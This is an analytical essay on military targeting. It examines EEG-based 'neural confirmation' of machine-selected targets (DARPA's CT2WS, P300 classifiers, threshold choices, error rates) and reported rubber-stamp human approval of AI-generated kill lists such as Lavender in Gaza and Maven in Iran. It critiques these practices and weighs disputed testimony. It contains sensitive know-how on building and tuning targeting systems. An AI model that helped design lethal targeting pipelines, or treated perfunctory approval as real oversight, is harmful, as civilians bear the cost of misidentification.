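# Neural Target Confirmation and Perfunctory Human Approval of Machine-Selected Targets

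## A machine proposes a target and a human confirms it

Armed forces use software to search camera feeds, phone records and intelligence files for people and things they might attack. The software produces nominations, which are proposals that a particular person, object or region of an image is a target. A human confirms or rejects each nomination, and then someone acts on the decision, for example by sending a patrol or dropping a bomb. Officials who defend such systems usually point to the human who reviews the nominations.

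The person who confirms a machine's proposed target may do very little. In neural target confirmation, a computer measures an operator's brain response to an image and treats that response as confirmation that the image shows a target. In perfunctory approval, an officer formally authorises the machine's nomination without any independent check that could show it to be wrong. Researchers have tried neural confirmation in laboratories and field trials, and perfunctory approval has been reported in real wars.

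*Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (DARPA, 2012) describes the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS), and was published by the US military's research agency at the end of a programme that began in 2008. A wide-angle camera on a tripod covers an area such as a stretch of desert, and software picks out the parts of the view that might matter. An operator wearing a cap of electrodes sees these images on a screen at about ten a second, too fast to stop and consider any of them. When one shows something the operator is looking for, the brain responds, the cap records the response and the computer marks the image.

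*‘Lavender’* (2024), a +972 Magazine investigation that rests on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, includes one officer's account of approving targets in the early weeks of the Gaza war. Software had scored each person on a list as a likely member of an armed group. The officer described spending about twenty seconds on each name, checking that it belonged to a man, and approving it, dozens of times a day. The Israeli military rejects the account. The operator in the cap would see two hundred images in those twenty seconds.

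### Software that nominates

A targeting decision-support system gathers, sorts and ranks information for the people who choose targets, but it does not release the weapon. The best-known American example, Maven, grew out of a problem with drone video. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching it for small anomalies, Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee. Maven's engineers thought models could sift the feeds and alert an analyst whenever an object of interest appeared. Stanley added that good computer vision was not enough, because analysts still had to carry the results through slides, fragmented systems and eight disconnected screens. Much of the time that could be saved was therefore between detecting an object and deciding what to do about it.

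Israel's systems use more than video. Sylvia (2025), in the yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean, distinguishes Gospel, which helps build target profiles of buildings and other fixed sites, from Lavender, which helps build profiles of people. Analysts then examine the profiles, and aircraft may strike. According to +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender was trained to recognize the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched for those characteristics across the population of Gaza, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100. People set the rating at which someone became a potential target, and lowering it added more names to the list.

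The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) described the "system" very differently to the *Guardian*, as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The IDF said that no AI predicts whether a person is a terrorist and that analysts must examine each target independently. If so, a human nominates targets using files the software retrieves, whereas +972's sources describe software that scores people before a human is involved. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges that a full test of the claims would need access to the IDF's systems, so outsiders cannot currently determine which account is right.

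### Reading a response from the scalp

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. According to *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels, 2020), the first work with a human EEG appeared in 1929. EEG needs no surgery, but the skull muffles the signal, and it is hard to tell which neurons are firing.

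One response, the P300, nevertheless stands out well enough for a computer to use. It is a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus that is, in the words of *A Methodological Framework for Explicit Control of the Speed-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), "infrequent and task-relevant". The item has to be rare among the others, and the person has to be looking for it. A photograph of a truck should produce a strong P300 in someone looking for trucks and a much weaker one in someone looking for dogs. The timing varies, and writing about military uses usually gives a window of roughly 250 to 500 milliseconds.

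Researchers commonly evoke the P300 with rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), in which images appear one after another in the same place. *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* gives the usual speed as two to ten images a second and describes recordings from the CT2WS project. Participants watched five-image clips at ten images a second. The targets were people or vehicles in natural settings, and there were nine background clips for every target clip.

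Someone tells the operator what to look for. The computer logs when each image appears and takes the stretch of EEG that follows. A classifier, a program fitted to earlier examples of responses to targets and non-targets, labels that stretch as one or the other, and the computer assigns the label to the image. The label describes the operator's response, so applying it to the image is an inference. Binnendijk and colleagues note that decoding tends to break down when the person, the task or the time frame changes, so it needs regular recalibration.

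A button would be simpler, but pressing it is slow. *A Cross-Session Dataset for Collaborative Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that people can detect a target in under 150 milliseconds, while the time they take to press a button varies so much that it is hard to tell which image they were responding to. At ten images a second, an uncertainty of 300 milliseconds covers three images.

All this makes the cap and its computer a brain-computer interface, a system that connects a brain to an external device. Such interfaces differ in what they read:

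- An active interface reads a deliberate mental command, such as imagining a push on a button.
- A reactive interface reads a response that a stimulus evokes, as in RSVP.
- A passive interface reads a background state. Gielas, writing on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2025, gives attention, stress and fatigue as examples.

The literature does not use these labels consistently. *Multimodal Neural Network for Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Brain Computer Interface* classifies RSVP as passive because the user does not have to concentrate on controlling anything. "Reactive" seems the better word, since the computer detects the operator's response to one particular image rather than the operator's general condition.

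*Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025), a legal analysis, illustrates the difference with a hypothetical unmanned ground vehicle armed with a machine gun. In the active version, a soldier looks around through the vehicle's camera, picks a target and fires by imagining the push of a button. In the reactive version, the soldier watches images of the surroundings by RSVP, and the gun fires as soon as the computer detects the brain's response to a target, before the soldier is aware of having seen one. In CT2WS, the brain's response only flagged an image, so a person could still review it deliberately before anyone acted on it.

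### The loop and the law

In debates about military AI, a human is "in the loop" if the system cannot attack until that person approves, "on the loop" if the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if it attacks with nobody able to intervene. These terms specify the person's position but not what the person does in it. The officer with the list is in the loop, and on a generous reading so is the soldier in Koecke's reactive version, because the gun waits for a signal from a human brain.

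Three members of the US House introduced a bill in July 2026 that would subject intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the "or", approval alone might be enough. But the bill would also make commanders verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, which directly addresses perfunctory approval. The Pentagon's existing directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a letter to the armed services committees, the advocacy group ARI (2026) complained that nobody has defined this phrase.

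The law of armed conflict says more about the decision itself. Three duties matter here, all of them in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
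- Precautions in attack: they must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it turns out that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol, but Koecke treats its targeting principles as customary law, which binds states regardless of ratification. The IDF say that their strikes follow the rules on proportionality and precautions. Human Rights Watch (2024), however, found that four digital tools in use in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which risks breaching distinction and other rules. Even correct identification does not settle whether a strike is lawful, because the fighter may be asleep in a house full of other people.

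"Article 36" has two meanings in this field. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Lawyers call this a weapons review. Article 36 is also a British campaign group, named after the provision, which brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into arms-control debates. The treaty provision does not mention human control, so a claim that "Article 36 calls for human control" can only be about the group.

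### Keeping pace with machines

The case for using neural interfaces in this arrangement begins with speed. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Studies Weapons That Can Read Users’ Mind* recorded an early form of this argument in 2017. The US defence secretary Ash Carter had said that the United States would never let an AI decide on its own to kill a person. His undersecretary, Frank Kendall, worried that weapons that wait for human permission would lose to enemy weapons that do not. Neuroscience seemed to offer a way to preserve the machine's speed by delivering the human's orders sooner. James Christensen of the Air Force Research Laboratory promised "humans on the loop", but expected future systems to respond to an operator's intent as much as to overt action.

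Binnendijk and colleagues make a stronger version of this argument in their RAND study. Some Chinese scholars foresee a "battlefield singularity", and some American scholars a "hyperwar", in which operations outrun human decision-making. If these scholars are right, according to the study, an interface to the brain may be the only way for humans to remain effectively engaged and keep up with machines. The same passage does not settle whether people could make meaningful decisions at that speed.

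The argument is weakest on saving time, because a neural interface removes only the delay between seeing and moving a hand. That delay may matter to a soldier under fire, as in Gielas's example of a vehicle that starts to evade before its driver has physically moved. But an officer who spends twenty seconds on a name would save perhaps one second. Finding out whether the man belongs to an armed group, and who lives with him, takes reading and thought, which the interface does not speed up. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, go further and warn that a faster link could leave less time for human thought and give algorithmic output more weight.

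The complaint that humans are too slow also appears in +972 Magazine's account of the list, which quotes a book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book describes a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them, and proposes a machine that would generate targets while humans kept the decision to attack. If the magazine's sources are right, the people making that decision then reviewed each target less thoroughly to keep up with the machine's output.

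Critics think this has become common. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The law and policy journal Just Security points to the first day of the American operation against Iran in 2026, when the US reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. That was ten times what it could process before Maven. Many people can work in parallel, so the figure does not give the time spent on each target, but it makes the critics' doubt reasonable. Representative Rob Wittman of the House Armed Services Committee, however, said he was confident that a human is in the loop during strikes (NOTUS, *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*), which could be true even if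 human approval is not enough to secure control.

### What is in use, and what there is to find out

Decision-support software is used in war, but neural confirmation, as far as the public record shows, is not. No public source describes a weapon that fires on an operator's P300. By 2012, DARPA had tested CT2WS at sites in Arizona, Hawaii and California. It then began handing the technology to the Army's Night Vision Lab. The introduction to Gielas's article describes the United States and China as field-testing brain-computer interfaces, while Mantellassi and Madziwa write that military neurotechnology is in its "very early stages", with much of the research still in laboratories. Both accounts can be true, because technology can be field-tested without being adopted, but the more cautious one is the safer guide to what soldiers have.

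Researchers have measured error rates for neural confirmation, but there is no wartime evidence about it. The evidence for perfunctory approval is testimony from a war, which the military concerned disputes, and no controlled study has measured the practice.

Two things are worth knowing about either check, and they can come apart. One is whether it carries information about the target. A confirmation does so if it is more likely when the nomination is right than when it is wrong, which a ratio can express:

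P(confirmation | target) ÷ P(confirmation | not a target)

Multiplying the odds that the nomination was right by this ratio gives the odds after the confirmation. An officer who approves every name has a ratio of 1, so the confirmation doesn't change the odds.

The other is whether the check amounts to control. That depends on what the person knows, how much time there is, whether a refusal would stop the attack, and whether the person actually judges the nominations. An operator's brain response could have a high ratio even though the operator decided nothing. An officer who has full authority to strike out any name but approves them all adds nothing to the odds.

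## What a brain response to a target image does and does not say

Someone decides what counts as a target before the operator sees any images. *Fuzzy Decision-Making Fuser (FDMF) for Integrating Human-Machine Autonomous (HMA) Systems* describes an experiment in which the target in each ten-minute block was one kind of object: stairs, containers, posters, chairs or doors. A photograph that showed both a chair and a container could be a target in one block and a non-target in another for the same viewer.

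In the CT2WS recordings, the target category was any person or vehicle. In the field, a commander, or whoever set up the system, would presumably choose it, and the brain response cannot correct a bad choice. Suppose a commander wrongly believes that an armed group drives white pickups and tells the operator to look for them. A strong response to a white pickup is then good evidence that the image shows a white pickup, but not that the armed group is using it.

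### From the instruction to the label

The operator then watches the images, which in CT2WS are small cut-outs called chips. The software has already discarded most of the empty ones. Each five-image clip in the CT2WS recordings counted as one item, so at ten images a second the operator had two items to judge each second.

The computer uses about a second of EEG for each image. At these speeds the stretches overlap, which mixes the response to one image with the responses to its neighbours. The response is also faint. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset for RSVP-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces*, recorded 64 people searching street scenes for humans. At an electrode on the back of the head, whether the image was a target explained only about 7 percent of the variation in voltage, even at the most informative moment.

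A classifier therefore has to combine signals from many electrodes and moments, and engineers have to fit it to the operator. In *EEG Dataset for RSVP and P300 Speller Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the P300 peaked at 315 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 85 milliseconds, so a classifier fitted to one person may be tuned to the wrong time for another.

Khosla, Keegan and Martin (2016), in *Optimal Rapid Serial Visual Presentation (RSVP) Spacing and Fusion*, a patent from HRL Laboratories, the company that developed CT2WS for DARPA, describe the usual remedy. The engineers fit the program to the operator's own responses to images whose contents they already know. The program then gives each new image a score, typically between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a label:

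score above the threshold → "target"; otherwise → "not target"

According to Khosla and colleagues, the threshold can be set for whatever balance is wanted between true detections and false alarms. Marathe, Ries and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance*, a study from the US Army Research Laboratory, used a common rule. They chose the threshold that gave the largest value of

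(share of targets flagged) − (share of non-targets flagged)

This rule ignores how rare targets are and how serious each kind of mistake is. One part of the experiment had twenty empty scenes for every target. At that ratio, a classifier that wrongly flags 10 percent of empty scenes produces two false alarms for every target shown. That is tolerable when sorting photographs, but not when firing at what they show.

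The operator chooses neither the category nor the threshold. An engineer who lowered the threshold after the session would reclassify some of the operator's "not target" responses as "target", even though nothing the operator saw or thought had changed.

### What the response is evidence of

A commander who reads that an operator has "confirmed" a target could take this to mean several things:

- Detection: the operator noticed something that matched the category.
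- Legal judgment: the operator judged that it was a lawful target.
- Decision: the operator chose to attack it.
- Endorsement: the operator approved of someone else's decision to attack it.

The P300 is evidence only that a person has detected a target. The most direct support comes from *Is Neural Activity Detected by ERP-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Task Specific?*, in which participants silently counted the targets, did arithmetic with them or memorised their positions. A classifier trained on any one of these tasks could pick out targets in the others. Much of the signal must therefore come from recognising the item, or from the extra effort that targets demand, rather than from what the person then does with it. An operator who wanted to shoot the man in the picture would presumably produce much the same response as one who wanted to warn him.

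The response also appears when there is nothing to decide. Participants in *EEGFaceSem* (2026) only made a mental note whenever an image matched an assigned attribute. They didn't press or choose anything, but the averaged recordings still showed a P300.

A legal judgment needs facts that a half-second view rarely contains, such as whether a fighter has surrendered or who is in the next room. Endorsing an attack requires a decision to endorse it, and the operator may not know that anyone is planning one. A large P300 is not clear evidence of approval either, because it might reflect an eager operator or a long wait between targets. *You Have Reached Your Destination* cites earlier work in which the P300 varied with the size of a reward, as well as evidence that the response grows with the time since the last target.

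Even the word "detection" needs qualifying. Marathe and colleagues asked 17 participants to look for people carrying weapons in pictures of a simulated desert city, shown at two pictures a second. They measured the classifier by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When all the non-targets were empty streets, the AUC was above 0.97, and the classifier mislabelled fewer than 10 percent of targets and fewer than 10 percent of non-targets.

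Marathe and colleagues then added pictures of unarmed people, which were as rare as the pictures of armed ones. The classifier labelled 39 percent of the unarmed people as targets. On average, the brain response to an unarmed person was weaker than to an armed one but stronger than to an empty street. They suggest that the early part of the response reflects attention turning to anything new, while the later part reflects the selection of targets.

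The ratio introduced earlier, between the chances of confirming a target and a non-target, depends heavily on what the non-targets are. It was at least 9 when they were empty streets, but could not have been higher than about 2.6 when they were unarmed people, even if the classifier had flagged every armed person. The harder comparison, with unarmed people, is the one relevant to the law of armed conflict, since EEG is not needed to avoid attacking an empty street.

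### How good is a single response?

Published P300 curves usually average many responses, because averaging cancels noise. The curve in *EEGFaceSem* is an average across participants. A system that confirms targets has to label an image from one response. Researchers call this single-trial detection, and it is much harder.

Lian, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *EEG-Based Target Detection Using an RSVP Paradigm*, showed participants digits on a black background, five a second, after telling them which digit to look for. With the faintest digits, single-trial accuracy was about 75 percent using 62 electrodes and 73 percent using six. Accuracy is misleading when targets are rare. One digit in ten was the target, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about 90 percent of the digits without finding a single target. Many researchers therefore report the AUC instead.

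More recent work tries to compensate for the weakness of the single response. *Group-member selection for RSVP-based collaborative brain-computer interfaces* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2024) still describes single-trial detection as limited, and combines the EEG of people who watch the same images at the same time. This reduces the noise, but it is odd to call an average of two people's responses a human's confirmation, because neither person produced that average. *A Methodological Framework for Explicit Control of the Speed-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) lets designers set speed and accuracy separately by choosing when the system has enough evidence to stop. Waiting for more evidence makes the label more reliable, but it uses up the time that the EEG cap was supposed to save.

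Marathe's participants also pressed a button whenever they saw an armed person, so their presses can be compared with the EEG results on the same task. When the other pictures were empty streets, their median d′, a standard measure of how well someone separates targets from everything else, was 4.25. If the evidence for targets and for non-targets follows bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.999, compared with roughly 0.97 for the EEG. Unarmed people made the task harder for the participants too. Their median d′ fell to 3.49, their typical reaction time rose from 515 to 603 milliseconds, and their error rate on targets more than doubled. They still seem to have told armed from unarmed people much better than the classifier did. The button therefore worked better than EEG at two pictures a second, and the case for EEG depends on higher speeds, where presses are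 hard to match to images.

Trumbo, Matzen and colleagues tested such a speed in *Through A Scanner Quickly*. Twelve American airport security officers watched bursts of fifty X-ray images of luggage, at ten images a second, and said after each burst whether it had contained a weapon. For a kind of weapon with a typical appearance, they answered correctly 98 percent of the time when the bag was seen from above and 65 percent when it was seen from the side. These weapons evoked a clear P300. For a kind whose appearance varies more, the officers found only 39 percent from above and 32 percent from the side, and the averaged EEG showed no P300.

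This counts against the hope that a person's brain registers what the person overlooks. It isn't conclusive, because the average included both weapons the officers had noticed and weapons they had missed, and the missed ones could have diluted a response to the noticed ones. Researchers dispute whether the P300 precedes awareness. DARPA described it as a response to things a person may not consciously notice, whereas *The use of P300-based BCIs in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* associates later brain responses of this type with more conscious processing.

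### Sorting, confirming and firing

How much the errors matter depends on how the label is used. The most limited use is sorting, where a person looks again at the flagged images before anyone acts. A false alarm then wastes a few seconds, but a target the computer misses may never get a second look.

Marathe and colleagues simulated a version of this in which a person relabels the images whose scores lie closest to the threshold. Relabelling the least certain 20 percent cut the errors on targets by 36 percent. To bring the error rate for unarmed people down to 20 percent, the person had to relabel about 30 percent of all the images, which would lengthen the job by 60 percent at a second per image. The simulation assumed that someone with unlimited time makes no mistakes. Requiring more certainty from the classifier without human relabelling barely reduced the errors on unarmed people, because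 the classifier was wrong about many of them even when its score was far from the threshold.

DARPA's trial of CT2WS is the best-known example of sorting. According to *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection*, the camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. Adding an operator wearing the EEG cap cut this to five, and the system recognised 91 percent of targets. DARPA put the miss rate with existing binoculars, cameras and portable radars at 47 percent or more. These are impressive results for a lookout. Someone can easily examine five false alarms an hour, but 810 would mean one about every four and a half seconds.

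The kind of false alarm matters, however. DARPA's examples are a passing bird and a swaying branch. If the remaining five false alarms came from the same pool as the original 810, the operator and the cap let through only about one in 160 of the software's mistakes. That is far better than the laboratory results would suggest, probably because birds and branches are easy to tell from people and vehicles. Khosla's patent gives a "dismount" (a person on foot) moving around a tree as an example of a true target. The trial tested whether the system could find people in a landscape, not whether it could tell fighters from civilians.

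The design also leaves open how much of the improvement came from reading the brain. DARPA compared software alone with software plus a person wearing an EEG cap, but a person pressing a button might also have dismissed most of the birds.

The announcement sets the five false alarms against "a total of 2,304 target events per hour" but never defines a target event, which has caused confusion. If these were all real targets, a person or vehicle turned up every 1.6 seconds, which is implausible for a lookout in the desert. Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering* takes the 810 false alarms to be part of the 2,304. A target event would then be anything the software flagged, and 65 percent of what it flagged would have been real. The figure may instead count the clips shown to the operator, since 2,304 is exactly 96 blocks of 24 clips and Khosla and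 colleagues used blocks of 24 in a test with footage from Yuma, one of the CT2WS sites, but this is a guess. Fox News' *Military's new binoculars read brain waves to find danger* also treats the 2,304 as all events, and then calls the result a 91 percent improvement. The fall from 810 to five is 99 percent, and the 91 percent is the share of targets recognised. Without knowing how many non-targets the operator saw, nobody can calculate what share of them the system wrongly flagged.

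A more ambitious use is to pass the label to another decision-maker as confirmation. A commander might receive a list that marks the entries to which an operator's brain responded. The mark doesn't show which category the operator was looking for or what threshold the engineer chose, so the commander could easily mistake "matched the description" for "judged to be an enemy". The commander might also treat the software's nomination and the operator's response as independent evidence, even though the software's cues may affect the response.

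The label could also trigger a weapon directly, as in Koecke's hypothetical armed vehicle, without anyone taking a second look. Apart from the legal objections, the threshold would then determine how many people the weapon wrongly fires at for each correct target. An engineer would have set that threshold before the operator put on the cap. A threshold that works well for sorting images cannot simply be reused for a weapon, because it was chosen when a false alarm wasted only a few seconds.

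### When most of the list is targets

The P300 depends on targets being rare, so it suits keeping lookout better than checking a target list. Targets made up about one in ten clips in the CT2WS recordings and between 1 and 4 percent of the images in the dataset from Zhang and colleagues. But most items on a list of nominations should be targets, if the software that selected them works well.

In *P300 response among children and adolescents*, participants listened for a particular tone, and their P300 was smaller when half of the tones were targets than when a fifth were. This suggests that target images would also evoke a smaller P300 when they are more common. According to *P300 brain computer interface*, people may miss the second of two targets less than half a second apart, an effect called the "attentional blink". At ten images a second, they could therefore miss a target in any of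 the four images after one they detect.

The decline seems to be gradual. *EEGFaceSem* used 20 targets in every 70 images, or 29 percent, and still found an average P300. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (2025) used almost the same proportion, deliberately keeping targets in the minority and following each one with at least one unrelated image. Both showed two images a second, which is slow for RSVP. A list in which nine in ten entries are targets is far above either proportion.

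The CT2WS software removed so many of the empty chips that the operator saw targets too often, which Khosla and colleagues warn makes the P300 harder to detect. In one field test, a sequence of 50 chips contained six targets on average. To fix this, the developers also removed every chip that the software rated above a set probability of containing a target, which they call dropping the "sure bets". This removed 54 percent of the targets in that field test and lowered the average to 2.75 per sequence.

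They then tested the method on one volunteer, using footage they had picked because it was crowded with targets. The AUC was 0.60 with the original sequence, not much better than guessing. It rose to 0.64 when the targets were spaced out, and to 0.72 when the images the software rated most highly were also removed. This is weak evidence, since there was only one volunteer and the footage was chosen to show the method's benefits, but crowded footage is reasonably similar to a list of nominations. The method makes sense for a lookout but would be perverse for a target list, because the nominations the software rated most highly would skip the human check.

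HRL Laboratories' *Visual attention distractor insertion for improved EEG RSVP target stimuli detection* (2016), a companion patent, instead pads the sequence with extra non-targets. If 90 of 100 nominations are right, it would take 800 filler images to bring the targets down to one in ten, and at ten images a second the operator could watch the whole sequence in a minute and a half. But the ten wrong nominations would stand out from the filler too. If the filler is empty streets and the wrong nominations are unarmed people, the sequence is like the one in Marathe's experiment, where the classifier flagged 39 percent of the unarmed people. Padding can restore a strong brain response without making it any better at separating right nominations from wrong ones.

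Designers could also reverse the task by telling the operator to look for mistakes, which should be rare on a good list. A P300 would then count as an objection and its absence as approval. This could only catch mistakes visible in the picture, and an operator who lost focus would produce no P300 and so approve every name on the list.

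## What a perfunctory approval does and does not say

An approval is perfunctory when the officer would have given it even if the nomination had been wrong. Review time does not determine this, because an officer can approve a nomination in five seconds for good reasons or spend an hour on it and add nothing. To catch a mistake, the officer has to consult a source other than the machine's output that could contradict the nomination, and has to be free to refuse if it does.

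A nomination also contains several claims: that a phone belongs to a certain man, that he is a member of an armed group, and that he is in a particular house tonight. Checking whether he is in the house does not test whether he is a member of the group. A reviewer can therefore check one claim thoroughly and another only perfunctorily.

Three invented cases show how the definition works. In the first, an analyst has followed a man for months through intercepted calls and informants' reports. Software nominates him as a target, and the analyst approves within five seconds. The approval is not perfunctory, because the analyst had already done the checking, using sources the software did not supply, and would have noticed a name that did not fit. But the approval is based on information that may be out of date. An analyst may know that a building was a barracks ten years ago without knowing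 what it is now.

In the second case, the software lists its reasons: the man changes phones often, belongs to a certain chat group and calls two known fighters. An officer studies these reasons for forty minutes and approves the target. The officer might notice that the reasons are weak, but could not discover from reading them that one is false. For example, if the man gave his old phone to a cousin who then made the calls, the list would not show it. The approval is therefore perfunctory about who made the calls, even though the officer took forty minutes.

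In the third case, a policy forbids officers to question the list. An officer may know that a listed man is a plumber who shares a fighter's name, but has to approve him anyway. Approval therefore doesn't change the odds that a listed man is a fighter. Whoever wrote the policy removed the check, so the officer has not been careless. A policy that allows checks without requiring them is harder to assess from outside, because an approval looks the same whether or not the officer checked.

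### Lavender

The reports about Lavender describe something close to that last, permissive policy. According to +972 Magazine, the software marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not require them to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. The army knew that the sources regarded about 10 percent of the results as errors, including people with a loose connection to an armed group or none. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This estimate counts people marked, not people attacked.

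The army usually bombed these men at home, at night, with their families present, because it found them easier to locate there. It used another program, "Where's Daddy?", to track them and time the strikes for when they had entered the house, so a mistake about one man could kill a whole household.

B., the officer who described spending twenty seconds on each name, also explained how the checks had shrunk, according to remarks reproduced by Common Dreams. At first, officers made sure that the machine had not made a mistake. Later they checked only that the target was a man, which they could do quickly by listening to the voice. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

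That is slightly too harsh, because listening to the voice can reveal one kind of mistake, a woman using the phone. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and that 20 of them are women. Listening removes the 20 and leaves 80 mistakes among 980 names, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to about 8. But a suspect may have passed his phone to his son, and the son will sound like a man. B.'s approval was fully perfunctory for every man or boy whom Lavender wrongly marked.

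The length of the list does not by itself explain such brief approvals. At twenty seconds a name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour a name, the work would take 18,500 hours, which a hundred analysts working eight-hour days could finish in a little over three weeks. These figures leave open whether the army could spare a hundred analysts and whether half an hour would have been enough.

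The sources put more weight on pressure from above. *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), the *Guardian*'s parallel report, also gives 37,000 as the number of targets the database had identified "at one stage". Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* relays more of the testimony. Before the war, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, superiors shouted at officers to bring them more targets. One officer trusted the software more than he trusted colleagues who, like him, were grieving for people killed that day. Grief may well distort judgment, which is a reason to let software score people but not to stop checking the scores.

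### What the Israeli military disputes

In its reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF denied that the database is a list of operatives whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions. It also said that it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, and it rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Days later, the military's spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024).

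Both sides therefore accept that the tool exists and that analysts used it to find suspects. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the two accounts partly consistent for this reason. It identifies the real issue as whether anyone vets the names before they go to the team that handles the strike.

The IDF's reply concerns what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did, so both could be accurate if officers ignored the directives for some weeks. But the officers also allege that the army authorised them to adopt the lists, which is incompatible with the IDF's version.

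The officers' version rests on fewer sources than the number of articles about it suggests. The twenty seconds and the voice check come from B. alone. The *Guardian*'s report contains the same remark about a stamp of approval, so the two investigations share at least one witness. Human Rights Watch drew partly on media reports for its document on the army's digital tools, so the document cannot count as separate confirmation of how officers approved names. No published order or log shows how many officers worked as B. did, or for how long.

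More testimony appeared in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a film named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) presents the film as the account of those responsible for killing civilians. According to the film's website, NAZA Documentary, 24 intelligence officers speak in it, four times as many as in the Lavender investigation. Yuval Abraham also wrote that investigation, so the film adds witnesses but not an independent team of reporters. The film is mainly about how the army calculated and approved civilian deaths before each strike. An army could do this carefully and still assume, without checking, that the targeted man belonged to Hamas.

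The military's answer to the film is a stronger objection than its answer to the *Guardian*. According to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official described targeting as a seven-stage process and claimed that all the interviewees had served in the first stage, with no access to the others. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion piece in the Jewish Chronicle, also doubts that they had first-hand knowledge of the decisions. The same objection might apply to the six officers of 2024, since +972 Magazine describes their first-hand involvement as using AI to generate targets.

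If the official is right, an officer who approved a name in twenty seconds was sending it on to six more stages. B. said that permission to bomb a man was subject to an examination of collateral damage, so he knew of at least one later stage, but that examination does not test whether the man is a fighter. The later stages would make up for the first if at least one of them used fresh intelligence to check this again, but not if all six treated it as settled. Outsiders cannot tell whether the army had a stage that made this check.

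### A target every 86 seconds

The American use of Maven against Iran has attracted the same suspicion, mostly because of its pace. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis, that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. The figure of one target every 86 seconds comes from the first day.

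Because many people can work in parallel, this rate does not give the length of a review. The relation between the two is:

reviews under way at once = targets per hour × hours per review

At 1,000 targets a day, hour-long reviews would occupy about 42 people around the clock, and 86-second reviews would occupy one. The rate is compatible with either length, and with much longer reviews if officers did some of the work before the war.

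The first days in Gaza suggest how much that earlier work can matter. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a commentary in +972 Magazine, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 targets struck. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. The army had presumably approved many of the 1,500 before the war, at whatever speed it worked in peacetime. Ben Daniel also gives the army's total after 35 days, 15,000, which allows a comparison with Iran:

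| Period | Targets struck | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, first 48 hours | 1,500 | 115 seconds |
| Gaza, first 35 days | 15,000 | 202 seconds |
| Iran, first 24 hours | more than 1,000 | under 86 seconds |
| Iran, first month | 13,000 | about 200 seconds |

In Gaza the average interval was longer over the five weeks, when officers were allegedly approving Lavender's names with little scrutiny, than in the first two days, when the army could still draw on its existing stock. Anyone who inferred review times from these rates would wrongly conclude that reviews took longer during the five weeks.

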